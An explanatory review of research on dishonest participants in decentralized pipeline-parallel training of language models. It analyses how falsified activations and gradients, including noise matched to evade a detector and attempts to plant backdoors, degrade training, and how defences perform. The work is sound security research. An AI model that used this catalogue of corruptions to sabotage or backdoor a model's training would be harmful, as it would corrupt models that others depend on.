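# How much damage a corrupted stage does in decentralized pipeline training

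## How does pipeline training over the internet work, and what can a corrupted stage change?

Pipeline parallelism trains a neural network that is too large for one machine by splitting its layers across several. Each machine runs a few consecutive layers and passes the result to the machine that holds the next few. Engineers built the method for datacenters, where one company owns every machine, and *PipeDream* (2018) already describes it in roughly its present form. More recently, people have begun using it over the internet, on hardware supplied by volunteers or paid strangers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, trained a language model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days, with each node holding only one slice of the model.

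Strangers can send false numbers, out of malice or to save themselves the computation, and the other participants then use those numbers in their own calculations. Three groups have measured the consequences. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, corrupted one slice of the pipeline while fine-tuning existing language models (training them a little further on new text). Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, trained models from scratch with corrupted workers among the honest ones to test a system, also named SENTINEL, that compares the values passing between machines with a running average of earlier values. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tried to plant a hidden behaviour while the training appeared to go well.

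### One batch through four stages

A pipeline stage is a block of consecutive layers. One participant holds it, or several participants hold identical copies. For example, a model might be split into four stages, with weights θ₁ to θ₄.

Stage 1 receives a batch of text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into vectors. It runs its layers on the vectors and sends the result, h₁, to stage 2. Stage 2 computes h₂ = f₂(h₁; θ₂) and sends it to stage 3, which does the same with h₂. The values passed forward are called activations. Stage 4 runs the last layers and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It then compares these probabilities with the actual text to compute the loss L, a single number that measures how bad the predictions were.

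The backward pass then retraces the route. Stage 4 works out how L would change if each number in h₃ changed slightly, and sends those derivatives, ∂L/∂h₃, to stage 3. They are activation gradients. Stage 3 needs them for two calculations, which are easiest to see in the simplified stage that *OptPipe* (2025) describes: a weight matrix W followed by a non-linear function σ. On the way forward the stage receives x, computes z = Wx and sends σ(z). On the way back it multiplies the gradient it receives by σ′(z), which gives ∇_z L, and from this it derives

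- the activation gradient for the previous stage, ∇_x L = Wᵀ ∇_z L
- the parameter gradient for its own weights, ∇_W L = ∇_z L · xᵀ

The parameter gradient never leaves the stage. It is the product of x, which came from the previous stage, and ∇_z L, which depends on what the next stage sent back. If either neighbour sends false values, an honest participant who does every calculation correctly still gets a wrong update.

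Most systems run several replicas of each stage, workers that hold the same layers and process different text. In the standard scheme the replicas average their parameter gradients and all apply the same update, θ ← θ − η·ḡ, where ḡ is the average and η the learning rate. *Memory-Efficient Pipeline-Parallel DNN Training* (2020) describes the arrangement as a set of parallel pipelines: activations stay within one pipeline, and only the weight gradients combine across them. (Live networks vary this. In the Agora run, replicas updated separately and averaged their weights from time to time.)

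### What a middle stage can falsify

Suppose the participant at stage 2 is dishonest. Its machine sends two messages to other stages, h₂ forward and ∂L/∂h₁ backward. Falsifying h₂ is forward corruption, and falsifying ∂L/∂h₁ is backward corruption. The participant could also alter the stage's own weights, as in the work of Ersoy and colleagues, or cheat in the averaging among replicas, which Dolatabadi and colleagues set aside as a separate problem with its own literature.

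A toy pipeline with four stages shows how far the effects of each corrupted value spread. Each stage multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 1. The pipeline's input is 1, the target is 2, and the loss is half the squared error. Without corruption, the output is 1, the loss is 0.5, and every weight has a gradient of −1, so all four weights should increase. Now suppose stage 2 sends a value with the wrong sign.

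| Gradient of the weight at | Honest pass | Stage 2 reverses the gradient it sends back | Stage 2 reverses the activation it sends forward | Average of four replicas, one of them reversing activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Stage 2 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Stage 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Stage 4 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Corrupting the backward pass spoils only the update to the stage before the corrupted one, while corrupting the forward pass spoils the updates to every stage. Stages 3 and 4 move in the wrong direction. Stages 1 and 2 move in the right direction, but their updates are three times too large because the output is now further from the target. Dolatabadi and colleagues make the same point about real models. False activations at one layer affect the forward pass of every later layer and the backward pass of all layers, while false gradients affect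 only the earlier layers.

The last column shows why averaging is a weak protection. Even with three honest replicas out of four, the one false message completely cancels the learning of stages 3 and 4 in this example. The cancellation is exact only because of the numbers chosen, but in general averaging dilutes the error without removing it. For small falsifications, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that the error in a stage's averaged parameter gradient is at most γ·G·ε, where γ is the fraction of the stage's replicas that send false values, ε is the size of the falsification, and G is a factor for how strongly the layers amplify it. Averaging reduces this bound only through γ. The proof treats the network as linear around the true values, so it gives little guidance when a stage replaces the whole signal with noise.

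Replicas can't guard against a corrupted stage by averaging their activations or discarding the outlier. Each replica processes different text, so the activations should differ, and their mean would be useless as input to the next stage. Lu and colleagues add that most organisers can afford only one pipeline, which leaves no second copy to compare. Robust averaging rules exist for ordinary data-parallel training, where every worker computes a gradient for the whole model. Krum, for example, selects a gradient that lies close to the others. In a pipeline with a corrupted worker at stage 2, such a rule would at best discard the bad parameter gradient from an honest worker at stage 3 and leave the corrupted worker in place. This might still limit the damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran Krum and a related rule, Bulyan, only in combination with SENTINEL, so their results do not show what robust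 averaging achieves alone.

### The corruptions in the experiments

Dolatabadi and colleagues define seven ways to replace a true vector x with a false one, x̂, and apply each to activations and to activation gradients.

| Corruption | Formula | Settings tested | What survives of the true signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant values | x̂ = c | all zeros; all ones | nothing |
| Random values | x̂ ~ N(0, I) | standard normal | nothing |
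| Scaling | x̂ = αx | α = −1, a sign reversal | everything, reversed |
| Random sign flips | x̂ᵢ = −xᵢ with probability p, otherwise xᵢ | p = 1%, 10%, 30% | all the sizes, most of the signs |
| Added noise | x̂ = x + ε, ε ~ N(0, σ²I) | σ can match the signal's own magnitude | the signal, under noise |
| Stale values | x̂ₜ = xₜ₋ₖ | k = 100 steps | a genuine signal, from an earlier step |
| Matched noise | x̂ = μ + z(s ⊙ ε), ε ~ N(0, I) | 90%, 95%, 99% | the mean μ and, loosely, the spread s |

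*SENTINEL* calls added noise "bias addition" and matched noise "invisible noise". Matched noise is a little less invisible than that name suggests, because it is wider than the real signal by a factor of z and contains no information about the text. The factor z is the point below which 90, 95 or 99 percent of a standard normal distribution lies, so it equals 1.28, 1.64 or 2.33. In a further test, the corrupted workers kept their own running average of past signals and sent values that drifted from it toward a fixed target.

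Lu and colleagues use only two corruptions, sign reversal in the forward pass and standard normal noise in the backward pass. The noise is much more severe because it replaces the signal, whereas a sign reversal loses no information and can be undone by multiplying by −1 again. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that activations are orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients, and offer this as one reason why false activations can do more harm. For corruptions of a fixed size, however, the same difference suggests more harm to gradients, since a vector of ones may be an ordinary size for activations but enormous for gradients. Applying the same corruption in both directions therefore rarely distorts them equally.

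The studies also differ in how often a corrupted stage sends false values. Lu and colleagues vary the attack rate, the share of training iterations in which this happens, and set it to 0.3 or 0.7. Dolatabadi and colleagues instead vary the share of replicas that are corrupted. In their main experiments, a quarter of the replicas at each open stage are corrupted, and a quarter of those become active at a time.

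### Reading the loss

For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The reported loss is the mean over many tokens, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.61.

Perplexity is e raised to the loss. The clean run on web text in *SENTINEL* ends at a loss of 3.82 nats, or a perplexity of about 46, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 46 equally likely tokens. Lu and colleagues report their main results in perplexity, while Dolatabadi and colleagues report loss. The same damage looks much larger in perplexity, because each extra nat of loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. For example, a rise in perplexity from 46 to 1,000 is a rise in loss from 3.8 to 6.9 nats.

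A useful reference point on this scale is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of V tokens, that probability is 1/V and the loss is ln V. The small model in *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) has a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, so its uniform loss is 9.01 nats. Most of the *SENTINEL* experiments are based on the Llama 3 design. *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (2024) gives Llama 3's vocabulary as 128,000 tokens, for a uniform loss of 11.76 nats. Training starts near the uniform loss because freshly initialised models give all tokens similar probabilities, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) shows.

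The loss can rise above ln V, the loss of a uniform guess, if the model is confidently wrong. A model can also be useless at a loss well below ln V, for example if it has learned only how common each token is and ignores the preceding text. "Collapse" here means a loss so high that the model has lost most or all of its use of context. "Quiet degradation" means that a run still converges but ends measurably worse than the clean run.

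### Harm that stops and harm that stays

A high loss during an attack can have two causes. A stage may be sending corrupted output, which makes the later stages' output wrong too. If the weights are undamaged, replacing that stage's worker with an honest one fixes the next batch. Alternatively, false gradients may have already damaged the weights, in which case the loss stays high after the attack stops, until further training repairs them, if it does.

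Lasting harm can also keep growing for a while after the last false message, because optimizers usually act on a running average of gradients. In the version that Dolatabadi and colleagues analyse, each step updates the average by v ← βv + (1−β)g and then the parameters by θ ← θ − ηv. With β = 0.9, a common choice, a false gradient enters the average with a weight of 0.1 and still has about a third of that weight ten steps later. The averaging also reduces the false gradient's initial effect on the parameters.

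Separating temporary harm from lasting damage to the weights requires measuring the loss when no stage is attacking. Lu and colleagues come close to this by leaving the attacked iterations out of their training curves. Without a defence, the loss on the remaining iterations stays high. Temporary harm can't explain that, so the attacks must have damaged the weights.

The validation losses in *SENTINEL* are harder to interpret because the description of the experimental settings leaves open whether corrupted workers keep sending corrupted activations during validation. This matters most clearly when those activations are all zeros. The layers of a Llama 3 model have no constant terms, so the zeros stay zeros through the remaining layers and every token gets the same score. The loss is then exactly ln V, where V is the vocabulary size, even if the weights are undamaged. The undefended run with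 zeros ends at 11.761. With a quarter of the workers corrupted at each of 13 middle stages, the chance that a path through one worker per stage avoids every corrupted worker is 0.75¹³, or about 2 percent. Once all the corrupted workers are active, nearly every validation batch would therefore pass through at least one. The final loss may reflect ruined weights, but zeros sent during validation could produce it without any lasting damage to the model.

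### The honest ends

Both studies of disruption assume that the first and last stages are honest. Lu and colleagues assume this because the organiser has the training data and the labels, and so runs the stages that handle them. The *SENTINEL* experiments keep the first layer and the last two honest, partly because these layers control the main flow of data and gradients. Corrupting them would also allow other attacks, such as poisoned text at the input or false labels at the output, which no check on the traffic between middle stages would catch. Ersoy and colleagues also place their attacker in the middle, because the edge stages allow different attacks, such as direct changes to the prompts.

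The assumption is reasonable for studying corruption between stages, but much depends on it. According to *Training Architecture*, documentation from Pluralis, the company behind Agora, the first stage draws the training text, and the last computes the loss and starts the backward pass. A dishonest last stage could therefore start every backward pass with false gradients and report any loss value. If the last stage is honest, the reported loss is accurate for the activations it receives, so an organiser watching the loss curve can detect any forward corruption large enough to move it.

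## What happens when one stage corrupts some of the steps in fine-tuning?

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) published the first measurements in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*. In 2024 Lu and colleagues published a revised version at ICML, a machine learning conference. The results tables in the two versions contain the same numbers, but only the 2023 version includes some details of the experiment, and the two versions describe the size of the damage differently.

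### The experiment

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned language models from three openly available families, OPT, GPT-2 and Bloom, with between 345 million and 7 billion parameters. The training data came from WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles), abstracts of arXiv papers, and OpenWebText (web pages). Each model ran as a single pipeline of six stages on six machines, so there were no honest replicas to dilute the false values. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the batch size was 4.

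One middle stage at a time sent false values, either reversed activations (the forward attack) or noise in place of activation gradients (the backward attack). The attacking stage could change during a run, because the 2023 version describes an attacker who manipulates a random stage. If the four middle stages took equal turns at an attack rate of 0.7, each would have sent false values on 17.5 percent of the steps. This would be closer to several dishonest participants taking turns than to one who cheats constantly.

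The table gives the perplexity after fine-tuning for the two models that Lu and colleagues tested with both attacks.

| Model | Text | Clean | Forward, rate 0.3 | Forward, rate 0.7 | Backward, rate 0.3 | Backward, rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | WikiText-2 | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| OPT-350M | arXiv | 22.6 | 20.9 | 1,384 | 56.1 | 1,384 |
| OPT-350M | OpenWebText | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
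| GPT2-1.5B | WikiText-2 | 40.1 | 56.4 | 2,504 | 25.5 | 788 |
| GPT2-1.5B | arXiv | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
| GPT2-1.5B | OpenWebText | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At a rate of 0.7, eleven of the twelve runs ended with a loss between 2.1 and 4.5 nats above the clean run, which makes the models useless in practice. The exception is OPT-350M on WikiText-2 under the forward attack, where perplexity rose only from 29.8 to 52.4, or by 0.6 nats. Lu and colleagues don't explain this result. If the backward-attack run on the same text was equally long, the forward-attack run can't simply have been too short for damage to build up, because the backward-attack run collapsed. The result could be chance, since the paper gives only one number per setting and no error bars.

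The 2024 text says that corruption at this rate raises perplexity to more than 200 times its clean value, but the largest ratio in either results table is about 87, for OPT-350M on OpenWebText. The 2023 text's claim that backward attacks raise perplexity at least sevenfold fits the table, where the smallest such ratio is 7.8.

Some of the collapsed runs ended at almost the same perplexity despite very different corruptions. For OPT-350M on arXiv, reversed activations gave a perplexity of 1,383.8 and random gradients gave 1,384.2. On OpenWebText, they gave 3,578 and 3,584. A plausible explanation is that the model had stopped using its input and made much the same prediction everywhere. The perplexity would then depend on the dataset and the vocabulary, and hardly at all on the attack. If so, these values are a ceiling, and a more severe corruption would not necessarily have raised them.

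### Which attack did more harm?

Lu and colleagues chose the forward attack for their later experiments "for its greater impact". It was the worse attack for GPT2-1.5B on all three datasets at both rates, but for OPT-350M the backward attack was worse in all six comparisons, although two were nearly ties. Since one attack reversed a signal and the other replaced it with noise, the table can't show whether false activations or false gradients are more dangerous in general.

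A false gradient affects only the stages before the attacker's. With attackers at stages 2 to 5, stage 1 therefore receives a false gradient in every attacked iteration, and stages 5 and 6 never do. The backward attack can still ruin the whole model because stages 5 and 6 depend on the output of the first four, and uncorrupted gradients are of little use to a stage whose input has lost its information about the text.

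How quickly noise ruins the early stages depends on the optimizer, which neither version of the paper names. In plain gradient descent, the step is proportional to the gradient, so noise much larger than the true gradient moves the weights far off course. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. This limits the damage from one noisy step but also shrinks the uncorrupted steps that follow it.

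### The attack rate

Another experiment tested forward attacks on four models, along with a defence, at an attack rate between 0.3 and 0.7. The 2024 version omits the rate, but the 2023 version reports the same numbers and gives the rate as 0.5.

| Model | Text | Clean | Undefended, rate 0.5 | Defended, rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | arXiv | 22.6 | 602 | 19.3 |
| OPT-350M | OpenWebText | 41.4 | 3,564 | 34.9 |
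| Bloom-560M | arXiv | 67.2 | 1,683 | 22.5 |
| Bloom-560M | OpenWebText | 122 | 3,985 | 61.7 |
| GPT2-1.5B | arXiv | 35.3 | 185 | 19.1 |
| GPT2-1.5B | OpenWebText | 53.4 | 2,435 | 36.6 |
| Bloom-7B | arXiv | 59.1 | 818 | 27.9 |
| Bloom-7B | OpenWebText | 103 | 3,077 | 52.6 |

All eight undefended runs failed badly, including both Bloom models. The values below combine the two experiments to show the change in loss, in nats relative to the clean run, for OPT-350M and GPT2-1.5B at three attack rates. They cover forward attacks only.

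| Model and text | Rate 0.3 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, arXiv | −0.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| OPT-350M, OpenWebText | −0.1 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| GPT2-1.5B, arXiv | −0.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 |
| GPT2-1.5B, OpenWebText | +2.9 | +3.8 | +4.1 |

In three of the four rows, there is no visible harm at 0.3 and severe harm at 0.5. Two points aren't enough to tell whether the change between them is a sharp threshold or a steep slope. A rate of 0.3 is not always safe, as the fourth row shows. Backward attacks at 0.3 also raised the loss of OPT-350M by 0.9 nats on arXiv and 2.2 on OpenWebText.

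Lu and colleagues suggest that the honest steps offset the false ones when the attack rate is low. In the toy pipeline of the previous section, one reversed activation would cancel three honest steps in the later stages, so those stages would stop learning at an attack rate of 0.25. The fine-tuned models often tolerated 0.3, which suggests that a false step cancelled fewer than three honest ones in those models. The break-even rate depends on how many honest steps a false one cancels, and it need not be the same for every model and dataset.

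For honest steps to offset corrupted ones, they must also be able to undo the errors. Even small errors may be enough to spoil training if they consistently push it in one direction. In *Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Quantization with Guarantees*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT2-1.5B across eight honest machines, which rounded the values they exchanged to a few bits to save bandwidth. With aggressive rounding, training converged to a much worse loss or diverged. Even when the rounding errors in the activations average to zero, the resulting errors in the gradients may not, because the later layers are non-linear. They fixed this by rounding only the change in each activation since the model last processed the same text, and training then converged almost as fast as without compression. The damage therefore doesn't depend only on the attack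 rate, and a stage that is slightly wrong at every step could do more damage than one that is badly wrong at a few.

### Why did some attacked models do better than the clean ones?

In seven of the twelve runs at a rate of 0.3, the attacked model ended with a lower perplexity than the clean one. The differences ranged from 0.07 to 0.45 nats.

Lu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the clean model memorised its training text and became worse at predicting other text. False values could reduce overfitting by making memorisation harder. In the 2023 version, they attribute the overfitting to the lack of dropout, a standard precaution that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They had turned dropout off because their defence compares a stage's output with that of an identical copy, and dropout would make the two differ. In the 2024 version, they attribute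 the overfitting to long training instead and do not mention dropout.

Overfitting is a plausible explanation, but neither version includes evidence that would establish it, such as a clean run whose training loss falls while its loss on unseen text rises. The explanation also requires the reported perplexities to come from unseen text, and neither version specifies whether they do.

It seems clear that the clean runs were poor. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) measured a perplexity of 22.0 on WikiText-2 for the original OPT-350M, without any fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues report 29.8 after clean fine-tuning on that dataset, which should have lowered the perplexity. The two groups may have measured perplexity differently, for example by giving the model different amounts of preceding text, so the gap of 0.3 nats is not exact. But the Bloom results also suggest poor clean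 runs. In *GPTQ*, the original 7-billion-parameter Bloom has half the perplexity of the 560-million-parameter version on WikiText-2 (11.4 against 22.4). After clean fine-tuning on arXiv abstracts, Lu and colleagues find almost no advantage for the larger model (59.1 against 67.2). These are different datasets, but it would be strange for a model more than ten times as large to gain so little.

The training settings are a possible cause. Wang and colleagues searched over four learning rates and batch sizes of 32, 64 and 96 to get the best performance from GPT2-1.5B. Lu and colleagues used one of those four learning rates for every model, but with a batch size of 4. Batches this small make the gradients noisier, and one pass through the data takes 8 to 24 times as many updates. The training curves in the 2024 version extend to about 3,000 iterations on WikiText-2 and 8,000 on arXiv, but neither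 version gives the length of the runs reported in the tables.

If clean fine-tuning was making the models worse, an attack could improve the results just by keeping the models closer to their original state. The figures for OPT-350M on WikiText-2 fit this explanation: 22.0 for the original model, 24.8 after the forward attack at a rate of 0.3, 27.7 after the backward attack, and 29.8 after clean fine-tuning. Both attacked models did better than the cleanly fine-tuned one but worse than the original. This explanation is compatible with the one Lu and colleagues offer, since overfitting is one way fine-tuning can do harm. It doesn't require the false values themselves to have any beneficial effect.

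A poor baseline matters much more for the small effects than for the large ones. An error of a few tenths of a nat in the clean run can't explain a rise of four nats, so the baseline doesn't account for the collapses at rates of 0.5 and 0.7. But such an error is as large as most of the apparent improvements at 0.3, and it could just as easily hide harm of the same size. The experiment is therefore unreliable for detecting small degradation. To measure that, Lu and colleagues would have needed the perplexity of each model before fine-tuning, a well-tuned clean run, and several repetitions of each cell.

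### Skipping the corrupted stage

Oddly, the attacked model ended with a lower perplexity than the clean model in all eight defended runs. For Bloom-560M on arXiv, the attacked model's perplexity was 22.5, a third of the clean model's.

In this defence, each stage recomputes the work of the stage before it, which Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate takes half of the computing resources. When the outputs don't match, a trusted server can narrow the source of the mismatch to two neighbouring stages. It then bypasses both and passes the activations to the stage after them. The method draws on *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016), which drops random layers during training but runs the full network at test time. These layers can be skipped because each adds a correction to the signal it receives, and the signal still passes through without that correction.

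Lu and colleagues speculate that skipping acts as a regularizer, a technique that reduces overfitting, but a test of deliberate skipping makes an effect this large hard to believe. *SkipPipe* (2025) describes a system that skips stages to speed up training and tests it on a 500-million-parameter LLaMa-type model. Without skipping in training, the model's perplexity on arXiv text was 8.59. Skipping 25 percent of the stages lowered it to 8.32, and skipping 33 percent raised it to 8.96. The defended runs skipped only about 17 percent of stages on average (two of six on about half of the steps), yet their perplexity was 15 to 66 percent lower than that of the clean runs.

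The more likely reason is again the clean baseline. Skipping also reduces the amount of fine-tuning. When a step bypasses two stages, they don't update, and Lu and colleagues also freeze the stage before them, because its duplicate sits on a bypassed machine and the copies have to stay identical. If the bypassed stages are in the middle of a six-stage pipeline, half of the model doesn't update on that step. At an attack rate of 0.5, about a quarter of all the layer updates would be lost. If fine-tuning was damaging the model, losing those updates would help, whether or not skipping has any further benefit as a regularizer.

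The training curves don't show which of these accounts is right. A regularizer normally raises training loss, whereas runs with skipping usually had a lower training loss than runs that restarted each attacked iteration. But restarting uses up steps, so at any given point the restarted model had gone through less of its data.

This casts doubt on the claim that skipping stages makes a model better than honest training would, but not on the defence's ability to prevent collapse. At a rate of 0.5, the defence kept perplexity between 10 and 102 times lower than in the undefended runs. The 2023 text correctly gives the maximum as 102.2, for OPT-350M on OpenWebText. The 2024 text gives it as 74.6, which is the highest ratio on arXiv alone.

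### Did the attacks continue during evaluation?

Neither version of the paper states whether the stages stopped sending false values when Lu and colleagues measured the final perplexity. They have published their code, so someone could find out by rerunning the evaluation with every stage sending correct values.

Measuring perplexity requires only a forward pass, so the false gradients in a backward attack can affect the result only through the weights they have already changed. The six backward runs at a rate of 0.7 had losses 2.1 to 4.5 nats above the clean runs, which is therefore direct evidence of damaged weights.

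The results for the forward attacks are less certain, since reversing signs during evaluation could raise the loss of a good model. The results at 0.3 suggest that this didn't happen. OPT-350M on OpenWebText, for example, ended at a perplexity of 38.3, or 3.65 nats. If reversals had continued on 30 percent of the evaluation batches and added two nats to the loss on each, the loss on the honest batches would have been 3.05 nats, a perplexity of 21, about half that of the clean model. That is hard to believe, unless the model had learned to cope with reversed signals and they added far less than two nats.

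Such learning is possible, because later layers can adapt to a reversed signal. This makes the results at 0.7 harder to interpret, since most of the training steps contained a reversal. A model that had adapted to reversed activations might do badly when evaluated without corruption. The training loss on unattacked iterations stayed high, which is consistent both with this adaptation and with a general loss of ability. Evaluating each model with and without the reversal would distinguish between the two explanations.

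## How far does each kind of corruption raise the loss in pre-training?

Pre-training starts from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that already works. A corrupted worker in pre-training therefore interferes while the model is doing most of its learning. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested twelve corruption settings in pre-training. They applied each setting once to activations and once to activation gradients on each of three collections of web text, for a total of 72 corrupted runs without a defence.

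### The undefended runs

The model follows the Llama 3 design and has 574 million parameters in 16 layers. Each layer is its own stage with eight replicas, so a run needs 128 workers. A run lasts 5,000 steps of 96 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. That is about 490 million tokens, less than one per parameter, so even the clean model is far from fully trained. Its final loss on C4, a filtered crawl of the web, is 3.82, while a clean run of 30,000 steps reaches 3.35.

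All workers are honest for the first 1,000 steps. Corrupted workers then start sending false values, with six more joining each round, until two of the eight replicas at each open stage are sending them. Dolatabadi and colleagues also trained larger models, but only with their defence on, so every final loss below comes from this model.

The clean runs end at a validation loss of 3.82 nats on C4, 3.84 on FineWeb and 3.78 on OpenWebText. The table gives the final validation loss of the corrupted runs, also in nats.

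| Corruption | Forward, C4 | Forward, FineWeb | Forward, OpenWebText | Backward, C4 | Backward, FineWeb | Backward, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 11.76 | 11.76 | 11.76 | 3.94 | 3.95 | 3.91 |
| All ones | 7.78 | 7.79 | 7.82 | 10.63 | 10.73 | 10.72 |
| Random values | 7.78 | 7.79 | 7.82 | 9.60 | 9.36 | 9.61 |
| Matched noise, three settings | 7.68 | 7.71 | 7.67–7.68 | 4.17–4.22 | 4.20–4.22 | 4.10–4.18 |
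| Stale values, 100 steps old | 7.68 | 7.69 | 7.70 | 10.16 | 10.02 | 11.51 |
| 1% of signs flipped | 4.67 | 4.69 | 4.61 | 3.98 | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| 10% of signs flipped | 4.62 | 4.72 | 4.58 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 3.95 |
| 30% of signs flipped | 4.57 | 4.56 | 4.52 | 3.93 | 3.97 | 3.91 |
| Sign reversal | 4.11 | 4.12 | 4.02 | 3.89 | 3.90 | 3.86 |
| Added noise | 3.89 | 3.90 | 3.84 | 10.81 | 10.57 | 10.95 |

In some runs the loss rose by less than one nat, and in the rest it rose by nearly four or more. None of the 72 runs ended with a lower loss than its clean counterpart, unlike the fine-tuning runs of Lu and colleagues, where mild corruption often seemed to help.

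The results are similar on all three datasets. In 21 of the 24 combinations of corruption and direction, the three final losses are within 0.15 nats of each other. Stale gradients are the big exception, with a final loss of 10.0 on FineWeb and 11.5 on OpenWebText.

The three datasets provide a bit less than three independent confirmations, though. All three are web text, and the runs seem to share a schedule, since in two that Dolatabadi and colleagues plot in detail, with different corruptions, a worker becomes corrupt at exactly step 4,411. If the runs also shared the choice of corrupted workers, an unlucky placement would affect the results on all three datasets.

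Differences of one or two hundredths of a nat are within the noise, but the smallest rise in the table, 0.06 nats, is probably real. The undefended runs have no error bars, so this estimate of the noise comes from runs that happened to nearly repeat each other. Each dataset has two clean runs, one with the defence and one without, and their losses differ by 0.002 to 0.022 nats. In some of the runs with corrupted gradients, the defence banned none of the corrupted workers, so those runs nearly repeat the undefended ones. Their losses differ by at most 0.025 nats.

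These rises can be compared with the effect of training for longer. On C4, a clean run of 30,000 steps reached a loss 0.47 nats lower than a clean run of 5,000 steps. If the loss falls steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps, adding noise to the activations (a rise of 0.07) raises the loss about as much as stopping the clean 5,000-step run at step 3,800. Flipping 1 percent of the gradient signs (a rise of 0.16) raises it about as much as stopping at step 2,700. These conversions are rough because the learning rate schedule differs between a short run and a long one.

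### Did the validation text pass through corrupted workers?

The forward run with zeros ends at a loss of 11.761 on all three datasets. This is nearly the same as the loss of a uniform guess over Llama 3's 128,256 vocabulary entries, including the reserved ones (ln 128,256, or 11.762).

This result almost certainly means that the corrupted workers kept sending false values during validation. A model with ruined weights would predict badly, but it would still score tokens differently. All 128,256 tokens get the same score only if the final layer receives zeros (or has learned identical weights for every token, which is hardly conceivable), and it receives zeros if a worker earlier in the pipeline sends them.

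It also had to happen on every route. In these experiments, a batch follows a fixed path: the third replica of one stage always hands its output to the third replica of the next. There are eight such routes, and each receives 160 validation sequences. If one route had contained only honest workers and the model still worked, the average loss over the eight routes would have been about 10.8. The actual loss was 11.76, which is too high for any route to have been untouched.

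That is roughly the result expected by chance. A single route has about a 2 percent chance of avoiding every corrupted worker, so the chance that at least one of the eight routes does is around one in six. The result also shows that the corrupted workers stayed active after their round began. If only six corrupted workers had been active at the end, at least two routes would have been free of them.

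If the other runs used the same procedure, all the forward results were measured with the corrupted workers still in the pipeline, so the table doesn't separate temporary harm from lasting damage to the weights.

Zeros could do little lasting damage, at least in the later layers. If a layer's input is zero, the gradients of its weights are also zero, so the later layers learn nothing false from that batch. The earlier layers are at more risk because the normalisation steps in a Llama layer divide by the size of their input, and gradients passing back through them become very large when that input is zero. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't report a validation run with honest workers swapped in, which would show how much lasting damage the zeros did.

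The backward results don't have this problem, because validation involves no gradients. A loss of 10.6 after backward corruption means the weights themselves are bad.

### Why is reversing the activations so mild?

Sign reversal in the forward direction raised the loss by only 0.2 to 0.3 nats. This is surprising, because every route had at least one corrupted worker and the average route had about three. In the toy pipeline with four stages, one reversing replica in four was enough to stop the later stages from learning. In the fine-tuning experiments of Lu and colleagues, reversed activations raised the loss of most models by several nats when they affected at least half of the steps.

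The likely explanation is that the later layers learned to undo the reversal, which loses no information. The attention part of a Llama layer hardly needs to adapt. It calculates how much one token draws on another by multiplying a query vector with a key vector, and reversing the input's sign reverses both, so their product stays the same. The feed-forward part reacts differently to a reversed input, so it could learn to recognise the reversal and correct it. The toy pipeline can't learn such a correction because it has only one weight per stage.

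The models of Lu and colleagues had less opportunity to adapt. Their learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the peak rate here is 6 × 10⁻⁴, 120 times higher. They were also trained in a single pipeline, with no honest replicas to steady the updates. Neither study shows that sign reversal is dangerous or harmless in general.

### What does a loss of 7.7 mean?

The loss ends between 7.67 and 7.82 nats whether the corrupted stage sends ones, random values, matched noise or stale values as activations, even though these have little in common. That is a perplexity of 2,100 to 2,500, compared with 46 for the clean run on C4.

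An obvious candidate for this level is the loss of a model that uses only how common each token is, so it predicts "the" with the same probability after every word. If token i makes up a share pᵢ of the text, the lowest loss this model can reach is the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ (Chung and Kim, 2025, *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*).

For a rough value of H, one can use Zipf's law, by which the r-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/r. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) studies the entropy of text that follows this law. For V = 128,256 tokens and an exponent of exactly 1, the calculation is short:

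- The shares are pᵣ = 1/(rZ), where Z = Σ 1/r ≈ 12.34.
- The entropy is H = ln Z + (1/Z) Σ (ln r)/r ≈ 2.51 + 5.60 = 8.11 nats.

Real text usually has a thinner tail of rare tokens than Zipf's law implies, so the true value should be lower than 8.11.

Chung and Kim's measurements give another estimate. With a vocabulary of 49,000 tokens, encoding 46 billion bytes of educational web pages from token frequencies alone takes 10.43 billion bytes. At the ratio of tokens to characters they report for the training data, this is about 9.7 bits per token, or 6.7 nats. The number differs from the one in the experiments here, which is unsurprising because the tokenizer and the text are both different.

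A loss of 7.7 lies between the two estimates, which is compatible with the idea but isn't a strong test of it. Anyone with the tokenizer and a sample of C4 could do the exact calculation by counting tokens.

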